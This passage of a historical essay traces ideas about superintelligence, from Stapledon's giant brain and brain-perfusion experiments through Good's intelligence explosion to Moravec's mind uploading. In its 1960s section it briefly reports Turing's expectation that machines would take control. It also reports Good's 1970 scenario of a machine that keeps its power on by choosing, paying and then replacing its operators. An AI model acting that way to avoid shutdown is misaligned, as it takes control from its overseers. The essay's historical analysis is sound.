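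Cooling from the outside would therefore fail, but blood could carry the heat away. If it flowed through each kilogram of tissue as fast as it does in a person's brain, the pump would have to move about 250 litres a second, the output of 3,000 resting human hearts. The blood would warm by less than half a degree. Industrial pumps can move that much liquid, so heat does not rule out the design. Growing the blood vessels would be much harder, since they have to pass within a fraction of a millimetre of every cell, and the largest vessels would take up a lot of space. The brain would also need more than two tonnes of sugar a day.

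The twelve-foot brain's weight, about 27 tonnes, is a more immediate problem. Brain tissue is very soft, and a human brain keeps its shape partly because it floats in fluid, which reduces its effective weight from around 1,400 grams to about 50. Bernal's cylinder has a similar bath. Stapledon describes none for his brain, so its cause of death is believable.

The turret is a much better design because its partitions carry the weight and attendants can reach a fault without cutting through healthy tissue. Stapledon describes electric radiators that keep the pigeon-holes warm, but tissue packed so closely would probably need cooling instead. A forty-foot sphere full of it would give off about 15 megawatts of heat, although the novel does not specify how much of the turret the cells occupy.

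The delay caused by distance is harder to solve by engineering. Depending on the fibre, a signal would take between a tenth of a second and two seconds to cross the turret, compared with 1 to 25 milliseconds to cross a human head. At the slower speed, which is more realistic for long connections in the brain, a thought that needed ten crossings would take a person a quarter of a second and the great brain twenty seconds.

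Thicker fibres would shorten the delay, because signal speed in insulated nerve fibres rises roughly in proportion to their thickness. But for signals to cross the turret as quickly as they cross a human brain, its long fibres would have to be about 80 times as thick as ours, and each would have more than 6,000 times the cross-sectional area.

The cells in any one pigeon-hole would still work at normal speed, so the great brain would behave rather like a large staff of ordinary brains with slow communications. This could suit astronomy but would make it poor at conversation. Bernal's design avoids much of this delay because radio covers 1,000 kilometres in about 3 milliseconds. Members of a compound mind in different cities could exchange signals sooner than opposite sides of the turret could.

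### Whether size buys intelligence

Even if engineers could keep an enlarged brain alive, there is only modest evidence that the extra tissue would make it more intelligent. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Gideon Nave and colleagues found 0.19 in about 13,600 British adults in 2019. Size therefore accounts for roughly 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in scores. A person whose brain is one standard deviation (about a tenth) larger than average would score 3 or 4 IQ points higher on average. The people studied all had brains within the ordinary range, so we cannot use these correlations to predict what would happen at 20,000 times the size.

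Comparisons between species suggest that the location of neurons matters as much as their number. In 2014, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the usual human figure. About 98 per cent were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex had only 5.6 billion, compared with around 16 billion in a human's. Stapledon's experimenters avoid this objection because they enlarge the hemispheres and suppress the rest.

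They would still run into a wiring problem. If each neuron in a larger brain connected to the same share of the others, the number of connections would grow much faster than the number of neurons. Larger brains are in fact more sparsely connected, but wiring still takes up a growing share of their volume. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski showed in 2000 that across mammals, from shrews to elephants, the volume of white matter (the long-distance fibres) rises as the 1.23 power of the volume of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies. If that rule held for a brain 20,000 times the size of ours, fibres would fill more than four-fifths of the cerebral hemispheres. No animal's brain is anywhere near that size, so the figure is only a rough guide.

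*Evolution of the human brain* (2014), by Michel Hofman, estimates that a brain built like ours would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present size, and become less efficient as it grew further. The figure depends on the model's assumptions about wiring and speed, and a designer who rearranged the brain might do better. It is reasonable to hope for a somewhat larger human brain, but Stapledon's twelve-foot brain is about 7,000 times Hofman's limit in volume, and the novel gives no reason to think that the extra tissue would do anything useful.

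### Keeping a brain alive

Bernal's cylinder does not require a larger brain, and physiologists had been working on its first component for decades. In the 1850s Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard cut off a dog's head, waited ten minutes and injected oxygenated blood into its arteries. The eyes and muzzle began to move again within two or three minutes, and stopped when the blood supply stopped. He believed the movements were voluntary.

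Later experiments cast doubt on his interpretation. *The Effects of Transfusion upon the Heads of Decapitated Animals* (1887), a translated report, describes how the French researchers Hayem and Barrier connected severed dogs' heads to the arteries of a living horse. When the blood arrived within ten seconds, the eyes responded to light and even to a voice, and the tongue tried to lap when a basin of water came near. After a delay of fifteen seconds these signs never returned, but blinking and attempts to breathe could continue for minutes, so blinking is poor evidence that the mind is still working.

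Bernal wrote that physiologists had already performed the experiment on a dog, which he called "three-quarters of the way" to doing it with a person. He did not name them, but he probably meant the work of the Soviet physician Sergei Brukhonenko, who built an early heart-lung machine called the autojector. In 1926 Brukhonenko stopped a dog's heart and kept its blood circulating for two hours, with a separate pair of lungs supplying oxygen, according to *Evolution of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, a 2025 review. Two years later he used the machine to keep a dog's severed head alive. Haldane introduced the English version of a 1940 film about this research. The film may show a re-enactment, but Brukhonenko's experiments are well documented. Machines of this kind later made open-heart surgery possible, so Bernal was right about the artificial circulation.

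He was too optimistic about the remaining quarter. The American neurosurgeon Robert White isolated monkey brains in 1963, supplying them with blood first from another monkey's circulation and then with a mechanical pump. *The history of head transplantation* (Lamba, Holsgrove and Broekman, 2016) describes how White grafted the brains of six dogs into the necks of six others in 1965. The transplanted brains survived for between six hours and two days, consumed oxygen and glucose, and produced electrical activity. They had no eyes or muscles with which to respond, so nobody could tell whether they were thinking, which is why Bernal had wanted instruments on the nerves.

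White's transplanted monkey heads are the best evidence that a mind can survive separation from its own body. In 1970 he attached four heads to the bodies of other monkeys. Within three or four hours each could chew, swallow and follow movement with its eyes, and recordings showed the electrical pattern of an awake brain. The heads did not survive long. Lamba and colleagues give 6 to 36 hours in one passage and nine days in another. The heads also had their own eyes and mouths, and living bodies supplied their blood. A bare brain on a machine lacks these advantages. *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)* (Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues, 2023) reports that most earlier attempts with monkey and dog brains produced only markedly suppressed activity.

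In 2019 Nenad Sestan's team at Yale showed that brain tissue can recover much later than Hayem and Barrier's ten seconds would suggest. The team took pigs' brains from a pork processing plant and, starting four hours after death, used a system called BrainEx to pump a blood substitute through them for six hours (*Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology*). NIH (2019), the US health agency that helped fund the work, reported that blood vessels worked again, fewer cells died and the tissue used energy. Some synapses, the junctions between neurons, were also active. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* (2025) adds that the evidence for synaptic activity came from a small number of neurons tested outside the brain. The whole brains showed none of the coordinated electrical activity that accompanies awareness.

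The Yale result leaves open whether such activity could have returned. The neuroscientist Lledo, in *Neither alive nor dead*, attributes its absence to a powerful anaesthetic. Two later experiments with pigs preserved large-scale activity. Shariff and colleagues left the brains of two anaesthetised pigs in their skulls but separated the head's circulation from the body's and ran it with a computer-controlled pump. The pump copied each animal's pulse, and brain activity stayed close to normal for five hours.

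Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, went further and removed the brains. When a machine alone supplied the blood, the faster electrical rhythms (alpha and beta waves) vanished within three to five hours in four of the five brains. When they added a living pig liver to the circuit, the rhythms lasted for the full six hours in all five brains. Bernal had suggested building the artificial support system largely from living organs.

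Guo and colleagues did not show that any of the brains could perceive, remember or decide anything. They associate alpha and beta waves with conscious activity, but call their study exploratory and their assessment of brain function limited. People often read too much into these rhythms. *The Applications and Future Prospects of Organ Medicine*, a 2026 review, credits combined brain and liver perfusion with restoring "signs of consciousness".

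By 2026 the technique was being used on human brains. Bexorg, a company that grew out of the Yale research, gets them from organisations that collect donated organs. According to Lledo, it has studied hundreds of human brains, using an artificial lung and kidney to refresh the fluid that runs through them. BioCentury's *Bexorg* (2025) describes the brains as "molecularly active", which they must be for the company to test drugs on them. Bexorg suppresses their electrical activity with an anaesthetic, and after 24 hours its researchers slice them up for analysis, as Imperial College's student newspaper Felix (2026) also reported. The company hopes to extend this period to two weeks.

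Bernal wanted the brain to last at least 300 years, about 110,000 times as long as Bexorg's brains do, and to be awake. Bexorg has good ethical reasons to keep its brains from being awake, so its results don't show how long a working human brain could survive on a machine. Even complete success would only give a scientist more time, not a quicker or more capable brain. Bernal relied on joining brains together for greater intelligence, which none of these experiments attempted.

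## Computers replace the giant brain, 1932–1970

Two years after Stapledon described his concrete turret, an American magazine printed *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), a story in which metal machines do the advanced thinking. It is set in 2538, when machines do all the necessary work and most people play games. Aliens attack with rays that kill every living thing but leave machines unharmed. Human and machine scientists put everything they know into a new thinking machine, F-1, which they finish in a day. F-1 uses a human scientist's hint about the hydrogen atom to build a better machine, F-2, and wrecks its own generators in the process. F-2 decides that F-1 is not worth repairing, because "my type is better". It later builds a mind of pure force, which attacks it, and then a second one, which sends the aliens home when only two people are still alive.

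Campbell's machines surpass people because they can change faster. One of the last two people says that man needs thousands of years to change himself, while a machine "overnight leaps ahead to new heights". Butler had compared how fast people and machines change in 1863, but he described people improving the machines, whereas Campbell has the machines make the improvements. Campbell never explains how F-1 knows what a better machine would be like, and he has a human supply the decisive idea.

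### How a machine could build a more complex one

Wilford Hall had doubted that a machine could produce one more complex than itself. John von Neumann answered this doubt in lectures in 1948 and 1949, quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI. Von Neumann accepted that simple automata, or self-operating machines, can make only simpler ones, but he argued that there is a "critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Above that size, each automaton could make others more complex than itself, and the process could become "explosive".

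His design has three working units and a tape. The first unit, a constructor, takes parts from a store and builds whatever the tape describes. The second copies tapes. The third runs the constructor, then the copier, and finally puts the copied tape into the new machine. If the tape describes all three units, the machine reproduces itself, tape included. If the tape also describes an extra device, the offspring will have it too, and any change to that part of the tape will pass to later generations.

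The offspring's design therefore depends on the tape, so a parent can build something more complex than itself if its tape describes such a thing, which answers Hall. According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann considered copying alone trivial, since crystals do it, and was looking for the least complexity that allows evolution. Taylor and Dorin's *From Idea to Reality* adds that he wanted complex automata that could solve real problems, and saw reproduction as a way to get them. Arthur Burks completed von Neumann's unfinished manuscript and published it with the lectures as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

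Von Neumann did not explain where a better tape would come from. Random changes would damage most tapes, and natural selection among the survivors would be slow. To improve quickly, the machine would have to write a better tape itself.

### A machine that could run any program

The general-purpose computer made that step easier to imagine. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that one machine, given the right instructions, could do any calculation that any other calculating machine could do. In 1948 engineers in Manchester first ran a program held in an electronic computer's own memory. When instructions are stored in memory like other data, one program can write or alter another, and people can improve what the machine does without rebuilding it. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) reported that programmers could by then modify their programs in minutes rather than weeks.

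In a 1951 talk, Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He described machines that keep learning, but did not suggest that they would redesign themselves.

Many scientists disagreed. Good recalled that speakers at conferences in those years often repeated that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do. He thought the saying had become less convincing because programs were already playing draughts and proving theorems. One program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by treating the triangle and its mirror image as two congruent triangles. The proof is very old, but neater than the one most programmers had learned at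 school.

### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby tried to show how a machine could exceed its designer. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, compared people who hope for a cleverer leader with Romans who needed more muscle. The Romans might have bred stronger slaves, but the great advance came when Watt drew power from steam. Ashby expected just as little from searching for exceptional people, because testers had found very few with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200. Machines gave a workman 10,000 times the power of his own muscles, and Ashby reasoned that an amplifier of the same ratio would give a brain-worker "an I.Q. of a million". The comparison with steam is much better than this figure, which is meaningless because IQ scores rank people against one another and ranks can't be multiplied.

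Ashby's central idea was that intelligence is the power to select answers, since producing them is easy. He took the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols, and supposed that each could have been any of 50 signs. There are about 2⁷³ sequences of that length, so 73 binary digits are enough to pick out the right one. By his calculation, if someone read the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as a code, every cubic centimetre of air would spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second. But the air would spell out false equations just as readily, so the true one would still have to be selected.

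Choosing one item from N equally likely ones is a selection of log₂ N bits. In Ashby's example, he needs a plumber and chooses Green over Brown, the only other one he knows, which is a selection of 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits. Ashby's 1-bit choice has led to a selection more than fifteen times as large. A designer could do the same by choosing a test and leaving the machine to find something that passes it, just as a stoker controls far more power than his arms supply.

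Bits measure how much selection the machine does, but not how difficult the selection is. A secretary using a thicker directory selects from more entries, but doesn't need to be more intelligent to do it.

Ashby had already built a small machine, the Homeostat, that selected in this way. It had four linked boxes, each with a needle. Whenever a needle strayed from the centre, the machine took new settings from a table of random numbers until all four were steady again. The settings had about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby had not worked out in advance which would succeed. He imagined a much larger machine that would search for an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed people, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family.

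A random search of that kind soon takes too long. Suppose a solution has 1,000 components, each with 100 possible values. There are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and testing one a second would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years. A machine that tested a million every microsecond would still need more than 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years. But if the machine can settle each component separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one a second.

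Ashby thought that most real problems can be divided, to some extent, into smaller ones. The machine could also save time by searching a model of the economy instead of the economy itself, which would do the public less harm. These ideas are reasonable, but someone has to discover how to divide a problem and which model to use. Making such discoveries is much of what people mean by intelligence, and Ashby did not explain how a machine would do it. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* presented the proposal to the public with another comparison, to a bulldozer's engine and its driver.

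### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, suggested in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that a machine costing perhaps $100 million might be good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would then occur, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

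Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". With the unstated steps filled in, his argument is:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is far better at it than any person.
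3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer, so it can design a better machine still.
5. These improvements continue fast enough, and for long enough, to leave human intelligence far behind.

The second step follows from the definition. The third is very plausible. If the first machine is the best that human designers can manage, a far better designer should be able to improve on it, unless people happen to have found the best possible design. The fifth does not follow from the others, so Good overstated the case when he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. Each improvement might be smaller than the last or take longer to find. Somebody also has to pay for each new machine and build it, which takes time, although a machine that improved its own program could avoid some of that delay.

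Good gave two arguments for the first premise, both about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that engineers who could build one could also build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

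Good's other argument was evolutionary. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but spent only about a million of them on human forms, so he concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby could then be built for many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. A genius's brain does take about as much food to grow and run as anyone else's, but this also means that a Newton's advantage probably doesn't come from extra parts. Brain size is only weakly linked to people's test scores, so a builder would need to know what else matters.

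Good also considered whether a machine might be too selfish to design its own replacement. He answered that such a machine could improve itself, for example by acquiring new equipment.

### The machine Good wanted to build

Good offered no blueprint, but he described a machine with a very large artificial neural network joined to an ordinary computer and a large information store. In the 1959 paper he had compared the network to the unconscious mind and the computer to the conscious mind. The computer would handle the kinds of thinking that people had fully analysed, and the network would handle the rest.

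Good wanted the network's local wiring to be partly random. He argued that a large enough random network would contain every smaller network the machine might need, so the designer could avoid some problems instead of solving them. He took much of this from work on the perceptron, a learning machine devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In a perceptron, points on an artificial retina connect at random to a layer of units, and training strengthens the units that contribute to correct responses. Good liked the approach but doubted the evidence for it. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, the experimental results had not been properly reported, and the claim that a perceptron could tell squares from circles was still a rumour.

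The network had to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at the same time. Good expected computers to reach a billion pulses a second, about a million times the rate of a neuron, but he put the number of neurons in the human cortex at five billion. If each fired up to a thousand times a second, together they could produce up to five trillion pulses a second, 5,000 times as many as a computer that handled one at a time. He admitted that much of this activity might only make up for unreliable parts, in which case a reliable machine could manage with less.

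Connecting so many units by wire would be difficult, so he suggested giving many of them a tiny short-range radio transmitter and receiver. Two units would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and closer tuning would make the connection stronger. Each receiver would need filters for many frequencies, so a machine with five billion units and a thousand connections per unit would need five trillion filters. The short range would let units in different places reuse the same frequencies, but it would also prevent the direct links between distant regions that a brain has.

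The machine would learn much as a child does, through reward and punishment. Each artificial synapse would have a fixed set of possible strengths. Its strength would have a small chance of rising one step when the synapse contributed to a success, and a small chance of falling one step when the synapse had gone unused for some time. Good kept the chances small because the machine would otherwise change too quickly to be useful.

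Good adapted the rest of the theory from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that a concept corresponds to a group of neurons that fire together, called a cell assembly. He added smaller groups, called subassemblies, which several assemblies share. An active assembly leaves some of its subassemblies active, and these help to call up related ideas.

Good also argued that the machine would have to store meanings. If people can express every idea in 100 different sentences, a machine that stored sentences would need 100 entries for each idea and 10,000 links to connect two ideas, while one that stored meanings would need only one entry and one link. He expected the network to learn meanings from experience, so its designers would not have to solve the philosophical problem of what meaning is.

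Good estimated that simulating a whole brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 for each of about 10 billion artificial neurons. At the same price per neuron, today's estimate of 86 billion neurons gives $860 billion. To show that the machine would be worth the money, he cited an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. An ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", although he said that "the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would provide more than £100 million, a thousandth of a Keynes, before the machine existed. That was about $280 million at the time, less than 0.3% of the estimated cost. He hoped that people and computers working closely together would achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants.

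Good's predicted dates varied. In 1959 he expected a really useful artificial brain to take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. This assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not before the end of the twentieth century. All three dates passed without such a machine. His preference for large neural networks that learn has held up much better, although today's networks run on ordinary chips without radio links.

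### How fast the improvement would go

Good did not estimate how strongly a machine's ability would affect the pace of further improvement, and the fifth step of his argument depends on it. A simple equation shows why:

dI/dt = c × I^k

Here I is the machine's capability, dI/dt is the rate at which it improves, and c is a constant. The power k determines how much a more capable machine speeds up further improvement. If k is 0, progress is steady however capable the machine becomes. The table starts with a capability of 1 and an improvement rate of 10 per cent a year.

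| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 50 | 12 | 148 | no value after year 20 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. When k is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so the machine keeps improving but at a slower relative pace. When k is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. When k is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, and the equation gives infinite capability after 20 years. A real machine would run short of energy, materials or possible improvements before then, and the equation would stop applying, but capability might already have risen enormously.

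People could fall far behind in all three cases, since a twelvefold gain in 50 years is already much faster than human brains evolve. Only values of k above 1 give the sudden break that the word "explosion" suggests. In 1959 Good expected something close to such a break, but for a different reason. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so only a short time would pass between having no very good machines and having a great many. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to give people longer to adapt.

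### Diminishing returns

The obvious objection is that k will be small because researchers make the easy improvements first. An editor of the volume containing Good's 1962 essay added a note saying that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make much progress on them. The general point is sound, though the editor's example, psychical research, was a poor one.

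Computer chips provide better evidence. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, because ideas had become harder to find. But transistor density had risen roughly 3-million-fold over the same period, so the effort per doubling had grown only in proportion to about the 0.2 power of density.

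This matters because Good's machines would do the research themselves, as AI already does in part. If research effort came from chips and grew in proportion to their density, k would be about 1.8, even with the diminishing returns that Bloom's team measured. The figure is only an illustration, because density is not the same as intelligence and even a clever chip designer has to wait years for a new factory. But it shows that research can keep getting harder without preventing an explosion, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty.

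Good also considered whether intelligence might have a limit that no amount of effort could raise. A brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, like an oversized business, and this could explain why people are not more intelligent. He preferred other explanations. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and people with larger heads might be top-heavy. A machine does not need a neck to support its brain, so he thought the odds were against such a limit. If there was one, he expected the great advances to come from specially bred men and women, who might then find a way for machines to get past it.

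### Thinking faster and thinking better

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Suppose machines take two years to design a computer that runs twice as fast. Running on the new computer, they do the same amount of work in one year, then in six months, and so on. All the doublings fit into four years, which is what the growth equation gives when k is 2. But the machines may be having the same thoughts as before, only sooner. If everyone in a society sped up together, the only change its members would notice is that the outside world had slowed down. Extra computing power could also be used to run more minds instead of better ones.

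The distinction between speed and intelligence is correct, but it matters less to people outside the machine. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would complete a century's thinking in about 53 minutes, and anyone competing with it would find it superior in practice. It could also use that time to look for a better design, so speed might lead to greater intelligence if better designs exist. Speed helps much less when the machine has to wait for a crop to grow or a patient to recover. Hutter also considered whether intelligence has an upper limit. If it does, the growth would eventually level off, though the limit could be far above the human level.

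### The idea reaches the public

In December 1968, Arthur C. Clarke, co-writer of that year's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, explained Good's idea in Playboy, which had several million readers. *The Mind of the Machine* describes "a kind of chain reaction" in which machines improve themselves, followed within a few computer generations by "a mental explosion". Clarke thought that each generation might by then last only a few months.

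Clarke quoted Good's line that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, but left out Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did quote Good's warning about playing with fire, but he expected human and machine societies to live side by side with little conflict. The machines would pursue their own affairs under the sea or in orbit. Perhaps a million people would share a planet that had mostly returned to wilderness, and nobody would need a job.

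The machines of 1968 gave Clarke little evidence for his confidence. He wrote that computers in California and Moscow were playing chess against each other, so badly that nobody could have suspected human help. A program called Doctor had conducted psychiatric interviews, and 60 per cent of the patients refused to believe afterwards that they had been talking to a computer. Clarke sensibly concluded that most conversation requires little intelligence. His confidence came from the argument that the brain is itself a machine, and from the example of aeroplanes, which fly better than birds although they are made of different materials. That is a good reason to think a superior machine is possible, but it doesn't show that one was near.

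Other writers paid more attention to control. In 1962 Good had imagined that the first two such machines, one American and one Russian, would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. He welcomed this as a route to world government. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a similar merger between the two superpowers' defence computers leads to a dictatorship. By 1970 Good was more worried. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he explained that people could not rely on switching off the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the subject and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

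### Why a machine seemed easier to build

By the 1960s engineers could mass-produce computer parts. In 1965, the year of Good's best-known paper, Gordon Moore of Fairchild Semiconductor predicted that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component would rise from about 50 to 65,000 by 1975. Nobody could manufacture neurons, so the cells of a giant brain would have to grow in place, with blood vessels beside them.

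Engineers could also test a computer as they built it. They could try each component on a bench, replace it if it failed, and run a program to find its mistakes. In a growing brain, a fault in the chemistry might go unnoticed for years while it damaged the rest of the tissue.

Computers had an even greater advantage in copying. A second machine could load from magnetic tape the first one's program and anything it had learned, while a second great brain would have to grow up and learn for itself.

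Signals also travel much faster in a computer than in a brain. They would cross a machine as wide as Stapledon's turret in about 60 billionths of a second, while nerve signals would need at least a tenth of a second. A computer running at a billion pulses a second would still go through 60 pulses before the signal arrived, so designers of fast machines also had reason to keep wires short. But they could make the parts smaller, which nobody knew how to do with neurons.

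A computer's owner could easily enlarge it by buying more memory, but nobody knew whether a larger machine would think better. Good reported a warning from his colleague R. A. Fairthorne that experiments on small artificial neural networks might be very misleading, as small models can be in mechanical engineering. Good's own idea of a critical size supported the warning, since a machine below that size might show little of what a larger one could do. A computer engineer who chose the wrong size could try another within a few years, whereas Stapledon's experimenters went through four hundred years of failure between the first great brain and the turret.

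## Uploaded minds and the brain's computing power, 1950–2005

Bernal and Stapledon both began with a living brain and planned to keep it alive, though Bernal had allowed for synthetic brain cells. From about 1950, some writers thought that a record of the brain might be enough. If a mind is a pattern that brain tissue happens to hold, someone might copy it without keeping the tissue alive, just as computer engineers of the 1960s could copy a program, along with anything it had learned, from one machine to another.

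### From tissue to pattern

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a passage from *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), reprinted by Brain Pickings (2018), he argued that people describe an organism by its pattern rather than by listing its molecules, and that a person remains while the body's material changes throughout life. He concluded that people are "patterns that perpetuate themselves" and that a pattern is a message (quoted in the IEEE Computer Society's *Norbert Wiener*).

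Wiener therefore asked whether a person could travel by telegraph. He saw no difference in principle between sending a telegram and sending a human being, but he saw a serious technical difficulty. A scanner would have to probe every part of the body and would destroy tissue as it went, so the person would probably die before the receiver finished building the replacement. He imagined a new living body at the other end and did not suggest running the pattern on a computer.

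Fiction writers soon put stored minds into machines. In Frederik Pohl's "The Tunnel under the World" (1955), Guy Burckhardt keeps waking up on the same 15 June. An explosion has killed everyone in his town, and an advertising executive has had their memories and habits copied into tiny robots that live in a tabletop model of the town. The executive tests a new campaign on them each day and erases their memories of it each night. Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956) is set a billion years from now in Diaspar, a city whose memory banks hold the pattern of every citizen, though only about one in a hundred is alive at any time. People live about a thousand years, choose which memories to keep, and return to storage until machines give them a new body.

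Storing people's minds doesn't make them more intelligent in either story. Pohl's robots are useful to the advertiser because they react just as the dead townspeople would have, and Diaspar has hardly changed in a billion years.

In 1971, George M. Martin, who studied ageing at the University of Washington, published a proposal in a biology journal that connected copying minds with greater ability. *First mind uploading proposal, 1971* (Prisco, 2010) quotes the main passage. Martin assumed that scientists would eventually learn to read out the information in frozen brains and transfer it to computers that worked much faster than neurons. The patients would become "post-somatic" beings, having outlived their bodies, and would contribute to culture at rates "far exceeding anything now imaginable".

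Martin's plan removed most of the work Bernal had given his surgeons. A frozen brain needs no artificial heart or lungs because it only has to keep its information until somebody can read it. But Martin left the reading to future researchers, and nobody in 1971 knew whether freezing preserved the information, since ice crystals damage cells.

### Moravec's operation

Hans Moravec, then a robotics researcher at Stanford University, worked out a procedure to let people keep up with intelligent machines. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1978), an article that *Analog* printed the following year, he expected machines to match people in about ten years and then outclass them. He rejected genetic engineering as a way to keep up because its products would still consist of protein, which breaks down outside a narrow range of temperature and pressure.

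In *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec (1989) also rejected a solution much like Bernal's, which was to move a human brain into a robot body. This would overcome most physical limitations but leave "the limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain", so he concluded that the mind would have to leave the brain as well.

The 1978 version of the operation goes as follows:

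1. A robot surgeon opens the patient's skull under local anaesthetic. The patient stays awake, next to a powerful computer with no program in it.
2. The surgeon examines a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface and works out its structure and chemistry without damaging it.
3. The surgeon writes a program that imitates the clump. Very fine wires give the program the same signals that the neurons receive, so that surgeon and patient can compare the results.
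4. The surgeon puts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain. When the patient presses a button, the relays connect the program in place of the neurons. The patient presses and releases it several times and should notice no difference.
5. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and starts on the next one.
6. When no brain is left, the surgeon disconnects the old body and gives the patient new senses and limbs.

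Gradual replacement deals with the difficulty Wiener found in his human telegram. The surgeon still destroys the tissue, but only after a working substitute has taken over, so the patient never has to survive without a complete brain.

The brain has 86 billion neurons, so the surgeon would have to replace 860 million clumps. This would take 27 years at one clump a second. To finish within a day, the surgeon would have to replace 10,000 a second.

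In Moravec's later version, the surgeon works on whole layers. The surgeon's hand, covered in microscopic instruments, rests on the brain and maps the top few millimetres by magnetic resonance, while antennas pick up the pulses passing between neurons. Electrodes replace the relays of the earlier version and, when the patient presses the button, override the tissue's signals with the program's. The hand then removes the layer, sinks a fraction of a millimetre and repeats the process until it reaches the brainstem.

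There would be only a few hundred layers, but each would contain hundreds of millions of neurons, and the hand would have to read and override them all at once. Hospital magnetic resonance scanners show details down to about a millimetre across, but a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains more than 10,000 neurons and 100 million synapses.

The patient's button is also a weaker check than it seems. Pressing it for a few seconds could reveal a program that responds wrongly, but not one whose connections fail to change with experience. A patient could pass every test and be unable to learn anything after the operation. In *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* (1994), Joe Strout, who ran an early website about uploading, called the procedure a neat idea whose complications "boggle the mind".

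Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) described gentler methods. In one, a patient wears a small computer for most of a lifetime, and it learns to predict everything he says and does. After he dies, it carries on in a mechanical body. This would need no surgery, but the copy would lack any memory or skill that the wearer never showed. In another, surgeons cut the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain and connect the cut ends to a computer. The computer passes signals across, learns from them and gradually takes over as the brain ages. Moravec compared this with Vernor Vinge's story *True Names* (1981), in which an old woman who is becoming senile writes programs to replace each ability as she loses it.

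### How an upload could exceed its original

An upload would begin with exactly the abilities of the person copied. Moravec thought its owner could then extend those abilities by speeding up the upload, copying it and editing it.

The simplest way to improve an uploaded mind is to run it faster. Moravec imagined a control that the surgeon leaves on "slow" during the operation, to match the rest of the brain, and that the patient later turns up to a thousand times normal speed. A year's thinking would then take less than nine hours. Bostrom called such an upload "weakly superintelligent" because it would have the same abilities as before and only use them faster. Running a program a thousand times faster takes about a thousand times as much computing power.

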